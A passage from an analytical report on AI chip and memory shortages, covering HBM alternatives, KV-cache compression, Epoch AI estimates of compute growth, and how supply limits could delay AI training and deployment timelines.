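GDDR, the memory on ordinary graphics cards, costs about a third as much per gigabyte as HBM3E, according to *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026). It is too slow to generate text well but fast enough to read a prompt. Huawei's 950PR, which has no HBM, is likewise used to read prompts, while other chips generate the text.

The paper tested a system that combines accelerators with different kinds of memory, on four models and three workloads. The system achieved up to 3.2 times the goodput (work finished within the required response time) of systems that use only one kind, and up to 4.8 times the goodput per dollar. The cost advantage may have shrunk as ordinary DRAM prices have risen.

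A chip can also use cheaper DRAM alongside its HBM. *Accelerating LLM Inference via Dynamic KV Cache Placement in Heterogeneous Memory System* (2025) describes this for Nvidia's GH200, which has 96 gigabytes of HBM3 and 512 gigabytes of LPDDR5X. The HBM delivers up to 4 terabytes per second, while the link to the LPDDR5X carries up to 0.9 terabytes per second. Reading the 16.4-gigabyte KV cache of the earlier 100,000-token conversation takes about 4 milliseconds from HBM and 18 milliseconds from LPDDR5X. Reading from both at once raises the chip's total bandwidth by up to 22%.

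The slower memory can also hold paused conversations, for example while an AI agent runs a program. SemiAnalysis reports that long agent conversations fill up the HBM, so operators have to move some KV caches to ordinary DRAM or solid-state drives. This shifts demand to two products that are also in short supply, though ordinary DRAM uses less wafer capacity than HBM.

Using ordinary DRAM alone would make sense if customers accepted slow answers. Patel thinks Anthropic could offer its Opus 4.6 model at half the speed for a quarter or a fifth of the price, even with HBM. He says Anthropic doesn't because nobody wants a slow model, and a task that takes an agent hours would take a day. "Nobody" is probably too strong, since Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic was encouraging customers to use its models at off-peak times, which only makes sense if some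 of their work can wait.

Another proposal keeps HBM's speed but reduces its capacity. *RPU* (2026) describes a version whose stacks have fewer banks and other storage structures but the same number of data lines. It costs more per gigabyte but less per unit of bandwidth, and is up to 2.4 times as energy-efficient. A system would spread the model over many of these small stacks. This suits companies that need very fast answers, but those that keep many long conversations in memory would still need the larger capacity.

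### On-chip memory and flash

Groq and Cerebras, two American chip designers, avoid HBM by storing data in SRAM, a fast memory made of transistors on the logic die. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the bandwidth of Groq's chip at roughly 80 terabytes per second, about four times that of Rubin. But the chip holds only hundreds of megabytes. At 500 megabytes per chip, storing the weights of Llama 3.1 70B would take more than 140 chips, even at one byte per weight.

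SRAM usually needs six transistors for each bit. If all 336 billion transistors in a Rubin stored data, they would hold 7 gigabytes, compared with 288 in its HBM. Matching that capacity would take about 41 times as much logic silicon as Rubin uses, and advanced logic wafers are also scarce. Cerebras gets tens of gigabytes by making a single chip out of a whole wafer, but large models still need several of these chips. SRAM is therefore useful for selling very fast answers, but it could not replace much of the world's HBM.

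High-bandwidth flash stacks NAND flash in roughly the way HBM stacks DRAM. Each stack holds more data than an HBM stack and has similar bandwidth, but takes much longer to start delivering data. A chip can hide part of this delay by requesting data early when its needs are predictable, as they are for a model's weights. Flash also wears out with repeated writing, which is a problem for KV caches because they change constantly.

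*FlashAccel* (2026) adds six flash stacks to a GPU that also has HBM. Compared with a GPU that has only HBM, this raised throughput per GPU by an average of 2.49 times and energy efficiency by 1.93 times, with a latency limit of 100 milliseconds. The comparison shows the value of the extra capacity but not whether flash could replace HBM. The technology is also at an early stage. An industry specification for the base die, cited in *When Is High-Bandwidth Flash Cost-Effective for LLM Inference?* (2026), had only reached version 0.7. If NAND prices fall in 2027, as TrendForce expects, flash will become more attractive.

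### Going back to 7 nanometres

Chipmakers can produce 7-nanometre chips without EUV, as SMIC does for Huawei. In the interview, the host asked Patel why TSMC's older lines could not supply another 50 or 100 gigawatts of AI chips. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a Blackwell chip performs only three to six times as many.

Patel replied that arithmetic speed understates the difference. He said Blackwell is about 20 times as fast as the older Hopper when running the open models DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens per second. Such models run on many chips at once, and DeepSeek's developer split one across 160 GPUs. Data moves at tens of terabytes per second within a chip, about 1 terabyte per second between chips in the same rack, and about 0.1 between racks. Each 7-nanometre chip does less of the work, so more data has to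 cross the slower links.

But that 20-fold gap is weak evidence of how much the process node matters, because Hopper and Blackwell both belong to TSMC's 5-nanometre family. Most of the gap must come from design, networking and packaging, and Patel accepts that a new 7-nanometre chip could include some of those improvements. Such a chip would still use more electricity for the same work.

Older nodes could help if N3 wafers or EUV machines were the only limit and customers would pay for less efficient chips. Older nodes would do little to ease a memory shortage, because a slower chip still has to read the same weights. Spreading the work over more chips would also take more packaging.

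### Denser DRAM

Memory makers hope to fit more bits on each wafer by changing the shape of the DRAM cell. Engineers measure a cell's area in F², where F is roughly the width of the narrowest line. Today's cell covers 6F², or 2F by 3F. In the next design, the transistor stands upright with the capacitor above it, and the cell covers 4F², or 2F by 2F. At the same line width, 50% more cells fit into the same area.

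Samsung made a working chip with this design in March 2026 and plans to move it to mass production lines in 2028, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Produces Sub-10nm 10a DRAM Working Die Using 4F Square, VCT* (2026), which cites the Korean outlet The Elec. SemiWiki's *The South Korean chipmakers accelerate shift to vertical DRAM architecture* reports that Samsung and SK hynix both treat the design as a step towards 3D DRAM.

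3D DRAM would stack many layers of cells within one die, as makers already do with NAND flash, whereas HBM stacks finished dies. The factory would deposit all the layers and then etch through them together, so one EUV pass could define features in every layer. As an invented example, suppose each layer held a third as many cells as a flat chip, because the capacitors lie on their sides and take up more room. Thirty layers would then hold ten times as many bits for about the same number of EUV passes. The gain could therefore be far larger than from the 4F² cell.

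Patel expects 3D DRAM by the end of this decade or early in the next. SK hynix includes it in its plans through 2031, according to 3DTested's *SK hynix reveals DRAM development roadmap through 2031*. Makers would still use EUV because the stacked features have to line up closely, but they would need many more deposition and etching machines. Refitting the fabs would take a long time, so 3D DRAM cannot relieve the present shortage.

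### Models that need less memory

Developers can store a model's numbers with fewer bits. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion weights, which would take up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each but take up only 500 at four bits. The chip then has a quarter as much data to read. Four-bit weights are less accurate because each can take only 16 values, but developers reduce the error by giving each small group of weights its own scale. Many models already use four bits, so another fourfold saving would require going down to a single bit.

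Shrinking the KV cache saves even more memory. In each layer of Llama 3.1 70B, 64 attention heads compare the new token with earlier ones in different ways. In the original transformer design, every head had its own keys and values. Llama's heads share them in groups of eight, so each layer stores only eight sets. Kimi K2.6 goes further and stores one short, compressed list per token, from which it reconstructs the keys and values for all heads. According to Epoch AI, its cache takes 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens. The table shows how much cache memory a single 100,000-token conversation would need.

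| Cache design | Bits per number | Memory for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, if heads did not share | 16 | 262 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with sharing | 16 | 33 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with sharing | 8 | 16 GB |
| Kimi K2.6, compressed | 8 | 3.5 GB |

Kimi needs about a fifth as much memory per user as the eight-bit Llama, although it has 14 times as many weights. Eight Rubins have 2,304 gigabytes of HBM, and about 1,800 are free once Kimi's weights are loaded. That is enough for about 515 conversations of this length, compared with 110 if each needed 16.4 gigabytes. The compression increases the arithmetic in the attention step to three to four times as much, but the logic dies are often idle while the chip generates text.

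Users can also share parts of a cache. Agents often resend the same instructions and files, and SemiAnalysis finds very high reuse of such text. If ten agents work on the same 80,000 tokens of code and each adds 20,000 of its own, the system stores 280,000 tokens instead of a million. The operator has to send each request to a chip that already holds the shared part, or copy that part to the chip handling the request.

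A sparse model needs much less computing per token than a dense model of the same size, but about as much memory. Kimi K2.6, for example, consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token. But different tokens use different experts, so all 500 gigabytes of weights have to stay in memory. When the chips serve more than about 100 users together, they also read nearly all the weights at every step.

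Speculative decoding reduces how often the chip reads a large model's weights. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so each correct prediction avoids a full reading of the large model's weights. Epoch AI estimates that this makes text generation about three times as fast, and the whole job, including reading the prompt, 1.6 to 2 times as fast.

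Better software may bring more gains. Epoch AI fitted its model of inference (running a trained model) to 111 tests of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips and found that the chips achieved only about 30% of their theoretical memory bandwidth. Some of the loss came from moving data between chips, so faster memory software alone could not recover all of it.

Memory savings stop increasing the total text a rack can produce once arithmetic becomes the limit. Using a simple model, Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs reaches this point at about 870 simultaneous users with prompts of 8,000 tokens. A smaller cache still lets the rack hold more conversations beyond that point.

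### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Comparing chips by arithmetic speed alone misses many of these effects. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that also accounts for memory and chip-to-chip communication (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Epoch AI combines each chip's score with that chip's sales data to estimate how much inference the world's chips can do.

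Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, by this measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power in eight-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic speed therefore supported about 77% more agent work than a year earlier. Patel's comparison of Hopper and Blackwell also shows a gain much larger than the increase in arithmetic speed.

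In its May study, Epoch AI estimated that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens per second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000. An index based on short chats could therefore rank chips differently from one based on agents' work. The 4.6-fold growth partly reflects an increase in the number of chips sold, so it does not measure how much more AI each wafer provides.

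### Do savings reduce the demand for memory?

Total memory demand is the memory needed per task multiplied by the number of tasks. If developers halve the memory per task, total demand falls unless people run at least twice as many tasks. Economists call the extra use that follows a saving the rebound effect.

In an ordinary market, the rebound in usage would have to be very strong to cancel the saving. Suppose memory makes up half the cost of running AI, close to the 47% share of capital spending that TrendForce estimates memory will take at the largest cloud companies in 2026. Halving the memory per task would then cut the cost of a task by only a quarter. Total memory demand would stay the same only if usage doubled in response to a 25% price cut.

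During a shortage, however, unserved customers can take up the saved memory without any price cut. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold. To close that gap, memory savings and other efficiency gains would have to roughly triple the number of tokens the same hardware can produce every year. The demand estimate is rough because it relies on token counts from Google and other providers, and those counts don't show how large the models were. Small models may account for much of the growth.

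Prices show that users have spent part of the savings on longer answers. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared more than 21,000 posted prices with models' benchmark scores. For a given quality, the price per token fell by about 52% a year. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, used more tokens. The 52% estimate is uncertain, because it changed by about two-thirds when benchmarks whose answers may have leaked into training data were left out. The study also cannot separate the extra tokens people used because tokens were cheap from those they used because reasoning gives better answers.

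Better models also make existing chips more valuable. Patel argues that an H100 earns more now than three years ago because it can produce more tokens from a much better model. That gives AI companies a reason to buy more memory even as each token takes less to produce.

Efficiency gains have probably not reduced memory purchases in 2026, because cloud companies are still ordering more than they can get. If growth in AI use slows, the same gains would let those companies serve customers with fewer new chips, and memory makers would lose orders just as their new fabs open.

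## What the shortages imply for the pace of AI scaling

Chip factories limit how much computing power, or compute, the world adds each year. An AI company's compute can still grow faster than the world's if the company rents a larger share of the total. The compute used in its largest training run can grow faster than the company's total if the run gets a larger share of the company's chips. AI capability also depends on algorithms, so a chip shortage affects it less directly than it affects compute.

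| What is growing | Growth a year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| New compute sold worldwide, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 2.5 years |
| Compute of the largest single data centre, since 2024 | 3.3 times | 1.9 years |
| OpenAI's compute, 2023 to 2025 | about 4 times | 1.7 years |
| Compute in the largest training runs, since 2020 | about 5 times | 1.4 years |

### How fast compute has grown

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. It presents this as growth in the total available compute, but fitted the trend to quarterly sales. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that quarterly sales had grown roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The 3.3-fold estimate averages the two periods, so 2.5-fold is a better guide to the next few years. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not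 statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its Rubin chips.

Growth in the installed stock of AI compute lags changes in sales growth. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the stock tripled in 2025, while the amount of newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too.

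Small differences in these rates add up quickly:

years to grow tenfold = log 10 / log (growth a year)

Compute grows tenfold in 1.9 years if it increases 3.3 times a year, in 2.5 years at 2.5 times a year, and in 4.3 years at 1.7 times a year. Growth would be roughly 1.7 times a year if memory supply were the limit and chips did not improve.

### If memory sets the limit

Nearly all large accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so growth in new compute is the product of two factors:

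growth in new compute = growth in HBM bits × growth in compute per bit

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, HBM revenue nearly doubled, although prices in the second quarter were lower than a year earlier, so memory makers probably shipped about twice as many bits. If new compute grew 2.5-fold, each bit supported about 25% more compute than the year before.

HBM supply will probably grow more slowly in 2027. TrendForce expects HBM's share of DRAM bits to rise from 9% to 13% during the year, an increase of 44%. Total DRAM shipments recently grew by about 4% a quarter, or 17% a year. Together these imply

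1.44 × 1.17 = 1.7 times as many HBM bits.

Rounding in the two shares alone could move the result to anywhere between 1.5 and 1.9.

Compute per bit depends on which chips the memory goes into. The table compares Nvidia's accelerators by their speed in eight-bit arithmetic.

| Accelerator | H100-equivalents | HBM | H100-equivalents per 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 80 GB | 1.3 |
| H200 | 1 | 141 GB | 0.7 |
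| B200 | 2.5 | 192 GB | 1.3 |
| B300 | 2.5 | 288 GB | 0.9 |
| Rubin | 8.8 | 288 GB | 3.1 |

Until 2025, Nvidia increased its chips' memory about as fast as their arithmetic speed, or faster. Rubin has 3.5 times the arithmetic speed of the Blackwell B300 but the same amount of memory, so a given supply of HBM supports more compute in Rubin chips than in Blackwell chips.

Epoch AI's figures imply that chip companies sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, they will sell 33 million in 2026 and 208 million in 2028. SemiAnalysis's figures imply HBM demand of about 4.4 billion gigabytes in 2026, so the chips sold that year would average 0.75 H100-equivalents per 100 gigabytes of HBM. If HBM supply grows 1.7-fold in both 2027 and 2028, that average would have to reach 1.6 by 2028 to sustain the growth in sales.

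If the rest of the market stayed at 0.75, Rubin, or chips with as much compute per gigabyte, would then need about 40% of all HBM in 2028. That means about 17 million Rubins a year, 20 times the current shipment rate. Nvidia has replaced its main product quickly before, so memory alone probably does not rule out growth of 2.5 times a year.

Logic wafers could be harder to get. At SemiAnalysis's rate of 6.4 Rubins per 3-nanometre wafer, making 17 million Rubins in a year would take about 220,000 wafers a month, a third more than TSMC's current target for all its 3-nanometre customers. To meet that demand, TSMC's new fabs would have to open on time, or newer chips would have to provide more computing power per wafer.

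Spending would also have to grow faster than it does now. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, so spending must grow about 1.9-fold a year for compute to grow 2.5-fold. AI investment would have to rise from about $1 trillion in 2026 to $3.7 trillion in 2028. The largest cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year, enough for compute to grow about 2.2-fold a year.

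The next table shows what happens if growth in new compute falls to 1.7 times a year from 2027, or if production stops growing. The stock at the end of 2026 is set to 1. The delay is the extra time needed to reach the same stock, compared with steady growth of 2.5 times a year.

| End of | Stock if sales grow 2.5 times a year | If they grow 1.7 times | Delay | If they stay flat | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
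| 2027 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3 months | 1.6 | 6 months |
| 2028 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 7 months | 2.2 | 14 months |
| 2030 | 39 | 12 | 16 months | 3.4 | 32 months |

In the 1.7-fold case, the world would have 70% less compute by the end of 2030 than on the current trend, but it would be only 16 months behind because compute on the current trend grows so quickly.

Rubin's gain is smaller for generating text, because its memory is only 2.4 times as fast as the B300's. Rubin Ultra has more memory per logic die, which would reduce compute per gigabyte again unless its dies are faster.

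### Do longer lead times slow scaling?

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would slow even without a shortage of any particular part. Investors do not know how much a far larger AI system would earn, so they invest in steps and check the returns after each one. Each step takes longer than the last because larger projects need things that take longer to build.

| What an AI company needs | Investment | Lead time |
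|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI estimated that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI had about $15 billion of compute at the time, and its spending was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would push this to around 2035, because the delays add up over successive rounds of investment. Epoch AI accepted that the effect could be about half as large, since SpaceXAI's Colossus data centre took only 122 days to build and companies can apply for permits before they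 have the money.

AI companies have not slowed down so far. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Both companies order their next data centres long before they know what the last ones will earn. Customers have also signed memory contracts that run to 2031, so they are not waiting for results at every step.

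In August 2026, Epoch AI studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. That could change if global AI investment has to reach several trillion dollars a year.

The physical half of the argument has proved more accurate, since a lack of cleanroom space limits chip production in 2026 even though buyers have the money for more chips. Lead times therefore seem to slow growth mainly by delaying supply after demand surges. If demand becomes more predictable, suppliers can start building earlier and shorten the delay.

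### Demand for tokens

The number of tokens AI companies process is part of the evidence that they could use more chips. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold.

Whether demand already exceeds capacity depends on the length of prompts. All providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second, by one estimate, including both input and output. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could easily handle that traffic if prompts were short, but with prompts of 128,000 tokens they could generate only 500 million output tokens a second.

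AI agents that work on software often need such long prompts. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens programmers would need if all of the roughly 14 million who use AI daily used it as much as the heaviest users do. Meta's employees each generate about a million output tokens a day, and some Apple engineers may spend $300 a day, which buys about 25 million output tokens from a cheap open model. At those rates, programmers alone would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The upper figure is eight times the capacity for long prompts.

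Compute use cannot exceed capacity, so excess demand leads to higher prices, usage limits or a switch to smaller models. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year and still not buy enough compute to meet full demand.

In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans argues that the crunch is temporary because it came from a single use, software development, and a trillion dollars or more of new data centres is on the way. The data centres will help, but they need chips, and much of the new memory and logic capacity will not open until late 2027 or 2028. Demand could also spread to other kinds of office work before then. If it does not, the crunch could be over by the time the new fabs open.

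### How long a leading lab can outgrow the world

At the end of 2025, the five leading AI developers together used less than half of the world's compute, according to the estimates for each developer in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
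| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the time, assuming chips take three months to install. Much of the compute not used by the leading labs ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other kinds of AI. The leading labs can therefore keep adding compute by outbidding these users, even if chip factories fall behind demand.

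Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and quadruple their compute every year. Their share after t years is

20% × (4 / world growth)ᵗ.

In Epoch AI's version of this example, the world's compute triples each year, and the two companies use about 80% of it within five years. If it grows only 2.5-fold a year, their share reaches 32% at the end of 2026, 51% at the end of 2027, 82% at the end of 2028 and 100% during 2029. If growth in new compute falls to 1.7-fold a year from 2027, their share reaches 100% in the second half of 2028.

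In practice they would have to slow down earlier. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's compute and need much of it for their own products. Other labs want to grow too, although they sometimes sell capacity to rivals. SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Such deals let one leading lab grow without adding to the world's total compute.

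Slower chip production in 2027 would therefore at first affect the leading labs mostly by raising prices. Smaller buyers would lose compute before the leading labs did. Once the leading labs use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as chip factories can supply it.

### Training runs can keep growing for longer

The largest training run needs only a small part of the world's chips. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is about 2% of total worldwide sales by the end of 2026, which will exceed 50 million if the trend since 2024 has continued. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs with almost twice as much compute as Colossus 2.

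Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's Hyperion is due to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. Even in the 1.7-fold case, the site would have less than 4% of the world's compute. A shortage could delay a site whose owner is late in the queue for chips, but it would not prevent a rich company from building it.

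Labs can also move chips from other work to training. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs. Suppose a lab uses 10% of its compute for its largest run. Without new chips, it could make the next run five times as large by using half its compute, but after that it could only double the run again, by using all of it. In its lead-time study, Epoch AI expected training compute to keep growing fivefold a year for one or two years after total compute slowed.

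Labs seem to ration other uses of compute before they cut training. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic made subscribers use up their limits faster at busy times and stopped some outside tools from using flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, as use of its coding assistant surged. OpenAI may have had other reasons to close Sora, and neither company has shown that the freed chips went to training.

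A lab cannot take compute from its customers for long, because their payments pay for its next chips. Cutting experiments is also risky, because researchers use them to learn which methods are worth a large training run.

Growth in training compute will probably slow for another reason. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year. This growth comes from larger computers and longer runs. *Slowdown After 2028* puts growth in the raw speed of the largest training systems at about 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026, and Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year. Multiplied together, these rates give almost exactly fivefold growth.

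Training runs cannot keep getting longer, because a lab that trains for more than about nine months would do better to wait for newer chips and methods. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027, with an uncertainty range of 2025 to 2029. Annual growth in training compute would then slow from about 5 times to 3.6 times, even if chips were plentiful.

### Whether better algorithms can make up for missing chips

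Recent progress in AI has not closely followed growth in world compute. Tech Jack Solutions reports that scores on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities rose by about 8 points a year before early 2024 and by about 15.5 points a year afterwards. At about the same time, growth in new compute slowed from sixfold to 2.5-fold. However, the labs' own compute was growing faster than the world's, and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks probably also contributed to the faster progress. A new training method like this can speed up progress temporarily.

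In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon, which measures AI agents by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human. They assume that algorithmic progress depends on compute investment, so in their model slower compute growth leads to both smaller training runs and fewer algorithmic improvements. Better algorithms could offset a chip shortage if researchers found them without needing more compute.

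As a hypothetical example, suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as useful, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Now suppose growth in training compute drops to 2.5-fold.

| Effect on algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Time for two years' progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown in compute | 15 times a year | 2 years |
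| Algorithms keep improving 3-fold | 7.5 times | 2.7 years |
| Algorithms slow in proportion to compute | 4.7 times | 3.5 years |

The largest uncertainty is whether AI can take over AI research. If AI systems could find better algorithms fast enough, each improvement would speed up the next, and progress could accelerate without any new chips. Researchers call this a software-only singularity. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that it does not happen, so their results are not evidence about whether it will.

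AI agents that do research also need compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. This growth will have to slow down soon, since a year of it would multiply usage by 4,096. In the meantime, researchers compete with customers for the same chips, and they also need chips to test their agents' ideas. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two earlier models, Davidson's and Epoch AI's GATE, in which research progress depends on both compute for experiments and how many tasks AI can automate.

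In October 2026, Epoch AI concluded that AI could not yet automate AI research. AI assistance can still make human researchers faster, and it may help them choose experiments that waste less compute. That would reduce the effect of a shortage but not eliminate it, unless a few small experiments could replace many large ones, which nobody has shown is possible at the frontier.

### Which timelines depend on chip supply

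Forecasts of very capable AI by the end of 2027 hardly depend on new factories, because most of the chips that AI companies will use by then already exist or are on order. In the 1.7-fold case, the world's compute would be only three months behind the trend, and the leading labs could make up for this by taking a larger share. An accident at a major fab or a war over Taiwan would matter far more than the present shortages.

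Forecasts for around 2030 are more sensitive to the shortages if they depend on training runs of a certain size. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* found that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Such a run would exceed GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) in scale by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. The main uncertainty in the study was whether companies would invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies now invest that much every year, and memory and logic wafers have become scarce instead.

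The largest publicly known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 1/400 of 2 × 10²⁹. Labs would reach 2 × 10²⁹ in early 2029 if training compute kept growing fivefold a year, in early 2030 at 3.6-fold, and in early 2032 at 2.5-fold. These dates could be too late, because companies disclose little about their newest runs and may have already done larger ones. The three-year gap between the earliest and latest dates still shows roughly how much the growth rate matters.

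Forecasts that rely on AI improving its own software depend less on factories than on how much compute the experiments need. A shortage could delay the predicted date by months if existing chips are enough, or by years if research needs ever larger experiments, as in the example where algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth.

Widespread use of AI is probably the most sensitive to chip supply. A lab can finish one large training run with a few per cent of the world's chips, but running millions of agents for long hours takes a large part of the world's compute. The first very capable systems could therefore arrive on schedule while most businesses wait for affordable access. In the 1.7-fold case, the compute to run these systems would be 16 months late by the end of 2030, unless each task needs much less compute by then.
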